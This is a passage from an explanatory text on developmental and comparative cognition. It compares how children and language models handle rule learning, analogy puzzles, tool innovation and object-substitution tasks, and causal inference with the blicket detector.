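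"Wug" also rhymes with "bug", "rug" and "mug", so a child might have formed its plural by analogy with one of those. In 1993 Sandeep Prasada and Steven Pinker asked adults about invented verbs that sounded unlike any English verb, such as "ploamph". They still readily accepted a past tense ending in *-ed*, which suggested that they had a general rule. But in 2003 Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that adults rate a regular past tense more highly when the invented verb resembles many regular verbs. A rule that applied equally to every verb would not produce that difference. The adults may have been combining a rule with analogy, or using several narrower rules, some of which they trusted more than others.

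Children can also recite number words before they understand them. Many two-year-olds can say "one, two, three, four, five" and touch a toy with each word. In the give-a-number task, which Karen Wynn used in the early 1990s, an experimenter puts out a pile of small toys and asks the child to hand over a certain number. Many children who can recite well past five grab a handful when asked for five.

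Children improve at this task in a regular order. At first they hand over an arbitrary number of toys, whatever number they are asked for. Then they give one toy for "one" and several for any other number. Later they can also give two, and some months after that three. A few learn "four" in the same way. After that they no longer seem to learn the numbers one at a time. Often around the age of three and a half or four, they start counting out the toys and can hand over any number they can reliably count to.

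This last change is the best evidence that a child has grasped a rule. If children were linking each number word to an amount they had often seen, they would have to learn "five", "six" and "seven" separately. A child who suddenly manages them all has probably understood that the last word in a count gives the number of things in the set.

To hand over five toys, a child also has to remember the target while counting and stop in time, which has little to do with understanding number. Wynn therefore also used a picture task in which the child only had to point. When asked for four, children who could hand over one toy but no larger number chose a picture of four things over a picture of one, so they knew that "four" did not mean one. When both pictures showed larger numbers, they guessed. It is therefore unlikely that they knew what "four" meant and merely lost track while handing over the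 toys.

A child can pass the task without fully understanding counting. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner (2012) tested children who could hand over whatever number an experimenter requested. The researchers told them how many things were in a box, added one more, and asked how many there were now. Many did not know that the answer was the next number in the count. They had mastered a kind of rule, "count until you reach the number, then stop", but had not yet connected it to the idea that each number is one more than the last.

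### Altered alphabets

The alphabet appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model's ability to continue "a, b, c" is weak evidence that it has grasped a rule, as is a toddler's ability to recite to ten. Analogy puzzles with letters seem to require more than recall. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? Most people say *pqrt*, because they replace the last letter with the one after it. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI first released in 2020, did better than people on most of the analogy tests they tried, including puzzles like this one.

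Puzzles of this type had been in print for decades, so a model's training data may have included them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore gave the solver an alphabet with some letters in different places, or one made of symbols such as % and &, as Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. If *m* and *t* trade places, the order runs *q, r, s, m, u*, and the answer for *pqrs* becomes *pqrm*. A solver who understands "replace the last letter with its successor" can use whatever order the puzzle supplies, while one who relies on the familiar sequence will still answer *pqrt*.

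People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and its successors up to GPT-4 (2023) did substantially worse on the altered ones. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar gap in most cases when they varied two other kinds of analogy, one using grids of digits and the other short stories.

Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models had trouble finding their place in an unfamiliar list, not with analogies. When GPT-4 could write and run code to keep track of positions, it did about as well as people on altered alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell had already checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, so the models understood the instructions. But naming one letter is easier than keeping track of a whole unfamiliar order while solving a puzzle. The drop in accuracy on altered alphabets shows that GPT-4 depended on the ordinary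 alphabet when it worked without code, but its success with code makes it hard to argue that it had no grasp of the relation.

### Analogies in pictures

In 2024 Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and colleagues moved the test from letters to pictures with KiVA, a set of 1,400 visual analogies based on tasks that young children can do. A picture shows an everyday object before and after a change, such as growing, turning, changing colour or becoming two objects. The solver says what kind of change happened, then exactly how the object changed, and finally picks the picture in which a new object has changed in the same way.

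Asking for each step separately shows where a solver goes wrong. GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 (both 2023) and MANTIS (2024) could often identify what had changed, such as the number of objects. They had much more difficulty saying how it had changed, such as by how many, and applying the change to a new object. Children and adults did better at all three steps. GPT-4V handled colour and size better than number, rotation and reflection.

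By 2025, models could often solve a harder kind of visual puzzle, and Mitchell's group examined how they reached their answers. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) created by the computer scientist François Chollet. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair changes into the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. Each ConceptARC puzzle depends on one basic idea, such as the difference between inside and outside. After the 2024 ARC competition, an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on one set of the original ARC puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

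Mitchell's group gave ConceptARC to o3 and to 2025 versions of Claude and Gemini, and asked them to describe the rule as well as complete the grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that did not fit the examples, or one that fitted but missed the idea the puzzle was about. The researchers had supplied the grids as rows of digits, with 3 standing for green and 8 for light blue. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini based its rule on the numerical properties of the digits. That rule worked for all the examples but then produced the wrong grid. People looking at colours could not have made this mistake. The digits gave the models an unintended pattern, much as the voiced consonants did for the infants in Marcus's first experiment.

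A stated rule may not show how a solver reached an answer, because people and models can both make up a rule afterwards. Mitchell's group checked for this and found that a model's rule almost always described the grid it had produced, even when both were wrong. So the rules probably reflected something of how the models reached their answers, although a model could still produce a grid some other way and then describe it accurately. The human figure of 90% also matters, because if people had stated the intended rule only 70% of the time, the models' score would have been better evidence of how hard it is to put rules into words.

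More recent models still struggled with some visual patterns. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process both images and text, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), Gemini 3 Flash (2025) and GPT 5.3 (2026), with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Even the best models struggled to choose the picture that completed a three-by-three pattern, and every model scored close to chance at recognising a rotated shape. Yet GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the mathematics questions that the researchers kept for comparison.

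The order of difficulty differed too. Compared with the models, people did relatively well at addition and badly at fractions. This suggests that models and children solved the mathematics questions differently, though one kind of question may also have been easier for the models to read.

### What new material cannot rule out

Testing a learner on new material rules out a memorised answer, but the new material may still share patterns with the old that the learner can use. "Wug" is a new word that rhymes with familiar ones, and an unpublished ConceptARC grid is still made of familiar digits. To rule out a statistical explanation, researchers therefore have to break whichever regularity connects the old material to the new.

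With language models, researchers can also vary how common the right answer is. Mitchell cites work in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was a sequence of words or letters less likely to have appeared in its training data, although the task was otherwise equivalent. This difference should not have mattered if GPT-4 was only applying a rule. GPT-4 may still have had a rule, though, because people also make more mistakes with unfamiliar material, even when they know what to do.

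Two learners can also pass the same test on new material for different reasons, then perform differently on the next test. Marcus suspected that Altmann and Dienes's network was treating each new syllable as a stand-in for an old one and had not learned the ABA rule. After training it on sentences such as *ga ti ga*, he gave it *wo fe wo* twice. He expected it to treat *wo* as *ga* and *fe* as *ti*. He then swapped the syllables and compared its responses to *fe wo fe* and *fe wo wo*.

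A learner who knows that the third syllable repeats the first should find *fe wo wo* surprising. The network's predictions were further off for *fe wo fe*, which follows the rule, than for *fe wo wo*, presumably because it had learned to predict *wo* in third place. Marcus did not know which sentence would surprise infants. After the failed replications, researchers would do better to try the comparison on older children, once they had checked that the children could learn the pattern.

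## Can children and language models find a tool nobody has shown them?

In 2002 three researchers reported a test of whether New Caledonian crows could choose the right tool. They put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube and offered a hooked wire and a straight one. After one crow flew off with the hooked wire, another, called Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out by its handle.

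Psychologists use the term "tool innovation" for making a new tool, or finding a new use for a familiar object, without a demonstration. Copying cannot explain it, because there is nobody to copy. The learner first has to work out what kind of thing is missing, which takes more than applying a known pattern to new material, as children do when they turn the made-up word "wug" into "wugs".

### Choosing, making and copying a hook

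Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn’t child’s play*, gave children Betty's problem. A bucket with a sticker inside stood at the bottom of a tall transparent tube that was too narrow to reach into. Each child had a straight pipe cleaner and an unhelpful piece of string, and had about a minute to get the sticker out.

The researchers compared this with two easier versions. In one, 4- to 7-year-olds were given a hooked pipe cleaner and a straight one, and tended to choose the hook. In the other, children who had failed to make a hook watched an adult bend an identical pipe cleaner into one. At least 80% then made their own and got the sticker. Without help, 7% of 4- to 5-year-olds and 36% of 5- to 6-year-olds had made a hook.

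Children might fail to make a hook for several reasons, and the three versions help to separate them.

| What the child lacks | Choosing between a hook and a straight pipe cleaner | Making a hook unprompted | Making a hook after watching an adult bend one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a hook would lift the bucket | Guesses | Fails | May copy the hook but not know what to do with it |
| The skill to bend a pipe cleaner | Chooses the hook | Fails | Fails |
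| The idea of making a hook | Chooses the hook | Fails | Succeeds |
| What most 4- and 5-year-olds did | Chose the hook | Failed | Succeeded |

The adult never put the hook in the tube or even held it the right way up, so a child who could only copy would have bent the pipe cleaner and not used it. Nearly all the children who made a hook went straight on to fish with it, so they knew what a hook was for but had not thought of making one until the adult showed them one.

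This gap closes slowly. *Why do children lack flexibility when making tools?* (Cutting, 2024) gives the 2011 success rates as just over half at age 8 and 80% at age 10. Rawlings (2022) notes that almost a third of 11-year-olds failed. *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* (Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck, 2024) pooled results from many versions of the hook task and estimated that children reach a 50% success rate at about nine and a half.

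### Why knowing about hooks is not enough

There is little support for the idea that the children had forgotten that pipe cleaners bend, or thought they were not allowed to bend them. Children who had just wound a pipe cleaner round a pen did no better. Colbourne and colleagues list other changes that made no difference: giving children time to play with the materials, telling them to make something, suggesting they try another approach, and having a puppet present the task in case an adult was intimidating.

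Cutting, Apperly and colleagues (2014), in *The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation*, suspected that children had each piece of knowledge but could not recall and combine the pieces when they needed them. They tested 110 children aged 4 to 6 and first let half of them practise bending. Only 13 of the 110 then made a hook. The researchers showed the rest a finished hook, but not how to make it. Those who had practised bending had now seen both parts of the solution within a few minutes.

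Among the 5- to 6-year-olds who had not yet succeeded, 18 of 22 made a hook with bending practice, compared with 9 of 24 without it. Among the 4- to 5-year-olds, 10 of 27 made one with practice and 6 of 24 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. So most of the older children could combine the two ideas once somebody had brought both to mind, but many of the younger ones still could not.

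Cutting and colleagues describe the hook task as an ill-structured problem. The child knows the starting situation and the goal, but isn't given the steps between them. Choosing between two finished tools is much easier because the child only has to imagine each one in the tube.

It is less clear which mental ability the children lack. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* reports that executive function did not predict which children would make a hook, and neither did a talent for producing many ideas. Executive function is the set of skills people use to hold a plan in mind, switch approach and resist a first impulse.

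Experience with a ready-made hook helps children make their own. Whalley, Cutting and Beck (2017), in *The effect of prior experience on children's tool innovation*, pointed out that Betty had been able to use ready-made hooks before she made one, while the children in earlier studies had not. They let half of a new group get the bucket out with a ready-made hook, then gave everyone only a straight pipe cleaner. At the first attempt, 9 of the 15 children aged 4 to 5 who had used a hook made one, compared with none of the 13 who had not. Among children aged 6 to 7, the figures were 14 of 15 and 9 of 15. Whether the children had chosen the hook over a straight pipe cleaner or been given it made no clear difference, so the benefit probably came from using or seeing the hook rather than from choosing it.

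These children still had to work out how to make the hook, but they no longer had to think of one. Their task was closer to emulation than to inventing a tool from nothing. The same is true of Betty's, so the contrast between the crow's success and children's failure is less striking than it first appeared.

Cutting suggests that the children also have difficulty because adults usually give them things that work, so children who expect to learn from an adult may not realise that they are supposed to invent something. In a 2019 experiment, Cutting and colleagues gave some children a straight pipe cleaner and a pipe-cleaner hook that was too big for the tube. These children were less likely to end up with a working tool than children who had two straight pipe cleaners. The children given the hook may have thought it was the answer and kept trying to use it.

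However, the big hook also required more thought, since children had to notice that it was the wrong size and plan how to change it. A faulty hook helped in another study, in which Karri Neldner and colleagues gave 3- to 5-year-olds a pipe cleaner with a good hook at one end and a curl at the other that stopped it going into the tube. Of these children, 45% made a working tool, compared with 14% of those who could not see a hook. If trust in adults were the main obstacle, the curled pipe cleaner should have misled children too.

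### What children keep from a demonstration

Children who can make a hook after a demonstration may have learned that a hook solves this kind of problem, or only how to bend this pipe cleaner for this tube. Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*

They first went back to a school three months after testing 4- to 6-year-olds there. Before any new demonstration, 71% of the younger children and 68% of the older ones made a hook, up from 0% and 16% at the first visit. They had no comparison group of children who had simply grown three months older, but the younger children at the second visit did far better than the older ones had at the first, so age can't account for much of the rise.

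In the next experiment the researchers changed the shape and colour of the container, bucket and pipe cleaner. After a demonstration with one set, 5- to 6-year-olds went from 5% success to 86% on the others, and 3- to 5-year-olds went from 4% to around half. So most of the older children could ignore irrelevant differences.

In the hardest transfer test, the tube stayed the same but the material for making the hook changed. Each of 146 children aged 4 to 7 had one turn with a pipe cleaner and one with a wooden rod, which became a hook when a short peg was fitted into one of its holes. Children who failed the first turn saw a demonstration of how to make a hook from that material, but the demonstration made no detectable difference to how they did on the second turn. In all, 102 children failed with both materials.

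A child who had understood that this bucket needs a hook should have had a head start. The children may have learned only a routine, "bend the pipe cleaner", or some may have known that they needed a hook without realising that they could make one from a rod and a peg. The earlier result with bending practice makes the second explanation plausible, because seeing a finished hook was enough for most 5- to 6-year-olds only when they had recently handled the material. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let the children choose between a finished wooden hook and a straight rod, although most children of this age would probably choose the hook without any training.

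### Other places and other puzzles

Most of these children lived in Britain, where other people usually make children's tools and toys. Bushman children in southern Africa have more practice at making their own, but when Mark Nielsen and colleagues gave them the hook task in 2014, the children had about as much difficulty as Western children. Researchers have since found the same with Indigenous children in Australia and children in the Congo. Colbourne and colleagues single out only one group as doing better, older children visiting a museum. Manufactured toys are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the difficulty, although the test itself may be unfamiliar to children everywhere.

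*It’s not who you know*, a 2026 study, reports that children's standing among other children did not affect how readily they innovated or imitated. The study used the hook task with three minutes instead of one.

Colbourne and colleagues asked whether children struggled with making tools or with working out how objects should fit together, so they used a puzzle that needed no tool-making. A ball sat on a platform inside a box, and a child could knock it off by poking a thin straw through a hole at the top. A gate blocked that hole until the child pushed a wooden rod into another hole at the bottom. In one version the gate then stayed open, but in the other the child had to hold it open with the rod while using the straw.

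| Age group | Gate stays open | Gate must be held open |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year-olds | 16% | 0% |
| 7-year-olds | 60% | 34% |
| 9-year-olds | 77% | 43% |

So children can fail to find a solution even when both tools are lying in front of them. Many explored very little, and 29 of the 45 who failed the easier version tried only one of the two tools. The scores of the youngest group, the five-year-olds, are harder to interpret, because some of them might not have managed the movements even if they had thought of the solution. Of the 32 who saw a demonstration afterwards, 13 still needed an adult's physical help with one of the tools. All 18 of the nine-year-olds who had failed succeeded on their own after a demonstration.

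Young children do well at some kinds of innovation. *Where innovations flourish* cites experiments in which 5-year-olds outdid older children and adults at finding unusual uses for objects. Knowing what an object is normally for can stop a person from seeing other uses for it, and 5-year-olds have had less time to learn normal uses, such as storing things in a box.

### A teapot in place of a compass

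Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik built a test around that conflict between what goes with a tool and what could replace it. Suppose someone wants to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. The ruler is associated with a compass but is not much help in drawing a circle. They could trace round the bottom of the teapot, even though teapots have nothing to do with geometry. The stove is an irrelevant option, included to detect guessing.

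The researchers asked two questions about such sets. One was which object would "go best" with the compass, and the right answer was the ruler. The other was which object would do the job, and the right answer was the teapot. Someone relying on association alone would choose the ruler both times, but someone who thinks about what the objects can do should switch to the teapot when asked which would do the job.

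The study tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and several language models. On the first question, people chose the associated object 84.9% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 83.3% of the time. On the second, adults chose the useful object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%.

The first question is a control. GPT-4 matched people on it, so its lower score on the second question had something to do with finding a substitute, not with the question format or unfamiliar objects. Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text might not be enough for tool innovation.

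But 75.9% is also far above what association alone would produce. A learner that always chose the object most closely linked to the compass would almost never choose the teapot, so it would score well below the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4 was evidently using something other than association most of the time. It trailed the children by 9.3 percentage points, a smaller gap than the 10.5 points between the children and the adults, which nobody took as evidence that children cannot innovate.

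Most children of the same age fail the hook task, but they score well on the substitution test because it only requires a choice. The right object is in the list, and a child who would never have thought of a teapot can notice that it is round. The child can also reach the answer by ruling out the other two. The test resembles picking the ready-made hook in Beck and colleagues' study, which 4-year-olds could do. It is a good test of whether a subject can see past an association to what an object could do, but a high score, from a child or a model, is not evidence that the subject could have come up with the tool alone.

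### Newer models and more lures

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new questions of this kind for *Reasoning about Affordances*, so that the questions could not have been in the models' training data. (An affordance is an action that an object makes possible.) They also made the test harder by including two associated objects instead of one. For example, someone who has to carry water without a glass can choose a plate, a fork, a swimming cap or an irrelevant object. The plate and fork are associated with a glass, but the swimming cap can hold water.

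*Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports how 100 people in Britain, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered the questions. GPT-4o did clearly worse than people when it had to name an object straight away. When the researchers told it to consider each object separately before choosing, its score rose by about 12 points to 85.0%, compared with 85.8% for people.

Yiu and colleagues had not given models this chance to reason step by step, so some of GPT-4's shortfall in the earlier test may have come from how it was tested rather than from a lack of ability. People were free to think before they answered, and 65% of those in the new study said they had pictured the scene.

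GPT-3.5's explanations often identified the property that mattered, but its choices followed the object's usual purpose. It described a swimming cap as keeping water out, then rejected it because people wear it on their heads. When asked to replace a broom, it classed a wig as a hair accessory and never chose it, whereas GPT-4o identified hair as a possible substitute for bristles and chose the wig every time. Focusing on an object's usual purpose also hinders adults in the experiments where 5-year-olds do better.

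GPT-4o did not match people on every question. Asked to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80% of people chose a ruler, while both models usually chose a vegetable peeler because a ruler is not sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that knowing a thin, hard edge will cut something as soft as cucumber may require experience of handling objects. This is only one question, though, and choosing a peeler makes some sense because it has a blade.

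In a second experiment, with 296 people and two more models, some subjects had nine objects to choose from, including four associated ones.

| | Four objects | Nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o, considering each object first | 86.0% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 51.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% |

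Scores drop partly because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more objects. If people choose at random when they don't know the answer, their score of 88.2% with four objects means that they know about 84% of the answers and guess the rest. With nine objects, they should then score about 86%. They scored 79%, so the extra objects must also have drawn them away from answers they would otherwise have got right. The same calculation for GPT-4o predicts about 78%, and it scored 71%. Because the extra objects lowered scores by similar amounts for people and the better models, there is little reason to think that only the models were relying on association.

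### Uncommon uses

The answer to a newly written question can still be in a model's training data. For example, people write online about using a towel as an oven glove, so a model trained on that text can suggest a towel without working out that it would do the job. One way to check for this is to compare how well a model does when the substitute is common and when it is rare.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *CreativityBench*. They used GPT-5.2 (2025) to split about 4,000 household objects into parts, list each part's properties, and generate about 157,000 possible uses for the parts. From these they produced 14,000 problems. Each describes a need and several objects, and the solver has to name the object and the part that would meet the need. For instance, the pointed tip of a key will open a taped box.

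The ten models tested chose the right object about half the time, but chose both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. Qwen3-32B (2025), which anyone can download, did best at 26%, while GPT-5.2 scored 18%. Models did worse when the solution was a rare kind of use or an unnatural one, as one would expect if they were partly drawing on uses described in their training data.

Ten people with scientific or technical training tried 100 of the problems and got the object and part right 14.6% of the time. Most of the models did better, so their low scores do not show that people are better at this. The people had to keep track of dozens of written properties, which they wouldn't do when looking for something to open a box with. Their scores depended less than the models' did on how common the use was. That difference would be more informative than the overall scores if it held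 up, but 100 problems split into several groups provide only weak evidence.

The way answers were marked may also contribute to the effect of rarity. Language models chose the official answer and checked it against the alternatives. The more unusual a use is, the more likely a sensible person would prefer something else on the list, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. Qian and colleagues tried to remove such problems, and a second model nearly always preferred the official answer to the wrong ones. But human reviewers rated the official answers only 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

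The rarity effect, in which models do better on more natural uses, did not reappear when the same group turned the test into pictures. In Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, a model sees a room and can ask for a closer view of any object or part before it answers. Alternatives with similar uses lowered scores in this version, whereas they had raised scores in the written one, perhaps by hinting at the property that mattered. Until researchers can explain these differences, the rarity effect is only suggestive evidence that models rely on familiar uses.

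All these tests still supply a list of objects. Describing a predicament and letting the model propose its own solution would be closer to making a hook. Qian and colleagues tried this on a small scale with 100 problems from a collection called MacGyver. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) scored 3.44 out of 5 for whether its plans could work, and 3.52 when it first had to list the objects, their parts and their properties. A language model scored the plans, and no people attempted the problems for comparison. Listing these facts first made little difference, which is consistent with the hook task, where a list of facts about pipe cleaners did not help the children much either.

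### Do language models only pass on what people have found?

Yiu and colleagues used their test to argue more broadly that language models are best understood as cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, which let people learn what others have already found out. Children also learn from other people, and copy so readily that they repeat even useless steps. But children also investigate the world and discover things that nobody has passed on to them. On this view, language models only pass on what people already know. Yiu and colleagues called this imitation, using the word more broadly than for copying someone's actions. In their sense, a model is still imitating when it produces a sentence nobody has written, or estimates the weight of a person three metres tall, by filling in from patterns in its training data. Innovation would mean going beyond those patterns.

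The substitution tests are strong evidence against the thesis that models can only repeat associations. GPT-4o chose wigs and swimming caps over the objects that text most often links with brooms and glasses. A defender of the thesis can point out that GPT-4o had read that hair is like bristles and that swimming caps are waterproof, and combined these facts with the task, but people do the same. Cutting lists small improvements, lucky accidents and new combinations of existing knowledge as the three ways human innovations come about. If combining known facts counts against a model, it also counts against the child who thinks of bending a pipe cleaner.

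Children's results on the hook task also weaken the contrast between children and models. Most 5-year-olds do not invent the hook, but nearly all can reproduce it within a minute of seeing it. By the standard that the thesis applies to models, children too are much better at receiving knowledge than at producing it. Yiu and colleagues have other evidence that children discover things for themselves, including experiments with unfamiliar machines, but tool-making is a poor test of that difference.

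None of these tests requires a solution that is new to the world. Cutting borrows a distinction from the philosopher Margaret Boden between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that nobody has had before. The hook is a new idea for the child, although people have used hooks since ancient times. Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a household problem whose answer would be new to them.

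Mathematics offers a better chance to test this, because experts can usually tell whether a result has been published before. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a series of AI-generated results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open for more than twenty years. The proof has a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. It implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement of something, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so a fast way to do it would also give fast ways to solve thousands of other problems that nobody can solve quickly. In Aaronson's account, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

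Aaronson also describes a new way to multiply very large numbers, released on the same day. The method children learn at school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Mathematicians had reduced this to about n log n, and David Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note on the new algorithm that they widely believed nobody could do better. The new method takes very slightly fewer steps. People had not found this method, so a system that only passed on what people had found could not have produced it.

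These are innovations in the stricter of Boden's two senses, which no child achieves in the hook task. The thesis is therefore false as a general claim about what systems built on language models can do. It may have been a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023, although even then the evidence from household objects was weaker than it looked.

A narrower claim could still be true, that learning to predict text is not enough by itself. Companies now also train their models by rewarding correct answers, and a model working on a proof can often have a computer check whether a step is valid. If the step fails, the model can try something else. This is much more like the investigating that Yiu and colleagues thought was missing than like consulting a library. The mathematical results do not show how far a model would have got without this extra training and checking.

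The benchmarks with household objects fit the narrower claim, because models get no feedback when an idea fails. When Qian and colleagues made models request object descriptions one at a time, GPT-5.2 answered after an average of 2.6 turns and its score fell from 14% to 8%. Like the children who tried only one of two tools, it often chose a solution before reading about the object that would have worked.

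In the picture version, Qian and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on examples of careful inspection and taught it to prefer conclusions the pictures supported over plausible ones they did not. Its score on rooms and objects not in the training examples rose from 16% to 42%, and it needed a third as many turns. The examples also taught it which properties make which uses possible, so more careful inspection may account for only part of the improvement.

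## Do children infer causes or only register associations?

Open umbrellas and wet pavements often appear together. Someone who has registered only that association can predict one from the other, but can't tell whether closing all the umbrellas would dry the pavement. Someone who knows that rain causes both can make the same predictions and also knows that closing the umbrellas wouldn't dry the pavement.

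Alison Gopnik and David Sobel invented the blicket detector to find out whether children infer causes or only register associations, and introduced it in *Detecting blickets* (2000). The detector is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects touch it. The experimenter tells the child that these objects are "blickets" and that blickets make the machine go. A hidden helper actually switches the machine on and off, but neither children nor adults guess this.

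No child has seen the machine or heard the word before, so nobody can have told the child which blocks are blickets. In many versions, the blocks look alike or differ in ways that give no clue. The experimenter therefore controls everything the child learns about each block, including how often music has played while it was on the machine. Children still know some general facts about machines, such as that many respond to touch, but these don't tell them which of two identical blocks will work.

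Gopnik and Sobel showed children aged 2 to 4 a blicket setting off the machine, then tried other objects on it and asked which of those were blickets. Even the youngest sometimes went by what an object did and ignored its colour and shape. In a control condition, the machine lit up when an object was present but had not caused it to light up. Children rarely called that object a blicket, so they were not just naming whatever was present when the machine lit up. But they may have gone by whether an object touched the machine, which takes only general knowledge about machines.

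### Two blocks on one machine

Children could not rely on contact in the next experiment, which Gopnik, Sobel, Laura Schulz and Clark Glymour published in 2001. An experimenter put block A on the machine and it played music. Block B alone did not make it play. The experimenter then put the two blocks on together twice, and the machine played each time. It had now played all three times A was on it and two of the three times B was. Children aged 3 and 4 said that A was a blicket 96% of the time and that B was one 41% of the time.

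The children might have been counting how often each block went with the music. In a second version, the researchers kept those counts the same but tested each block only by itself. A worked three times, and B failed once and then worked twice. Now the children called B a blicket 81.5% of the time, so the counts alone could not explain their answers.

The 41% figure still looks high for a block that did nothing on its own. Young children tend to answer yes to questions, so the researchers asked 30-month-olds to choose one block instead. In the first version 78% chose A, and in the second 47% did.

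A child could have got this far by linking A to the music and the music to the word "blicket". The researchers therefore gave 3- and 4-year-olds a problem that these links would not solve. B did nothing on the machine, A started the music, and the experimenter put B back beside A while the music went on. Then she asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had not seen anyone stop the machine by taking a block away, but 75% of them removed only A. When B had also started the music by itself, half of them removed both blocks at once.

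Associating block A with the music isn't enough for a child to know how to stop it. The children also had to draw on a belief they already held about machines, that removing what started an effect will usually stop it. They could not have copied the action or learned it through reward. But they could still have used a simple associative rule to learn which block mattered, and then used that knowledge to work out how to stop the music.

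### Changing your mind about a block you cannot see

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule of this kind. Each object has a strength, which changes whenever the object is present:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the objects present)

The outcome is 1 if the machine plays and 0 if it does not. A more surprising outcome produces a larger change. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and two new blocks, A and B, start with strengths of 0. The first time they set off the machine together, each gains 0.5 × (1 − 0), or 0.5. The second time, their strengths already add up to 1, so neither changes. If A then sets off the machine alone, its strength rises to 0.75, and if it fails, its strength falls to 0.25. B is not on the machine in that trial, so its strength stays at 0.5 either way.

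A learner who reasons about causes should revise their judgment of B after finding out whether A works. If A fails, B must have caused the music. If A works, A is enough to explain the music, and the learner no longer has any special reason to suspect B. Psychologists call this second inference backwards blocking, because what the learner finds out later about A weakens the earlier case for B.

Bayesian inference expresses this reasoning in numbers. The learner gives each possibility a probability and revises the probabilities after each event. Suppose that each block has a 1/3 chance of being a blicket, regardless of whether the other block is one, and that the machine plays whenever at least one blicket is on it and never otherwise.

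| Which blocks are blickets | At the start | After A and B work together | If A then works alone | If A then fails alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only B | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Chance that B is a blicket** | **1/3** | **3/5** | **1/3** | **1** |

After each event, the learner drops the possibilities that the event rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The probability that B works rises from 1/3 to 0.6 when the pair works. It then falls back to 1/3 if A works alone, or rises to 1 if A fails alone.

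Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik tried this with 3- and 4-year-olds in 2004, using a set of identical wooden blocks (Sobel, 2011). The children always said that B was a blicket when A had failed alone, but only 31% of the time when A had worked alone. When the experimenter asked them to make the machine go, they put B on by itself 84% of the time if A had failed and 19% if it had worked. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no difference between the two cases.

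The match between 31% and the 1/3 in the table is a coincidence. About half the blocks in the warm-up were blickets, so a Bayesian learner would have started from about 1/2 and returned there. Also, the 31% is the share of children who said yes, which doesn't measure how likely each child thought the block was to be a blicket.

### How old is old enough?

*Dancing on the ceiling* (Beaton and Benton, 2024) explains a weakness in the 2004 comparison. The comparison is between a case in which B should seem more likely to be a blicket and a case in which B should seem less likely, so either change alone would produce a difference. Three-year-olds called B a blicket 100% of the time when A had failed and 50% of the time when A had worked. Children who could work out that B must be the blicket when A is not, but otherwise guessed, would produce the same percentages without any backwards blocking.

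In a better comparison, the child sees A and B work together, then sees an unrelated block, C, work alone. That gives no information about B, so the probability that B is a blicket should stay at 0.6 in the example above. If children call B a blicket less often after seeing A work alone than after seeing C work alone, they have used what they learned about A to judge B less likely to be a blicket. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues made this comparison in 2009 and found backwards blocking in 5- and 6-year-olds but not in 4-year-olds.

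Four-year-olds may only need to know more about the machine. Beaton and Benton used an animated detector with a meter beside it. Some children learned that one blicket filled the meter halfway and two filled it completely. They then saw objects A and B fill it halfway together, and A fill it halfway alone. A was therefore a blicket and B was not, because two blickets would have filled the meter. Other children learned that the meter never went above halfway, however many blickets were on the machine, so B could have been a blicket or not. A third group had no training.

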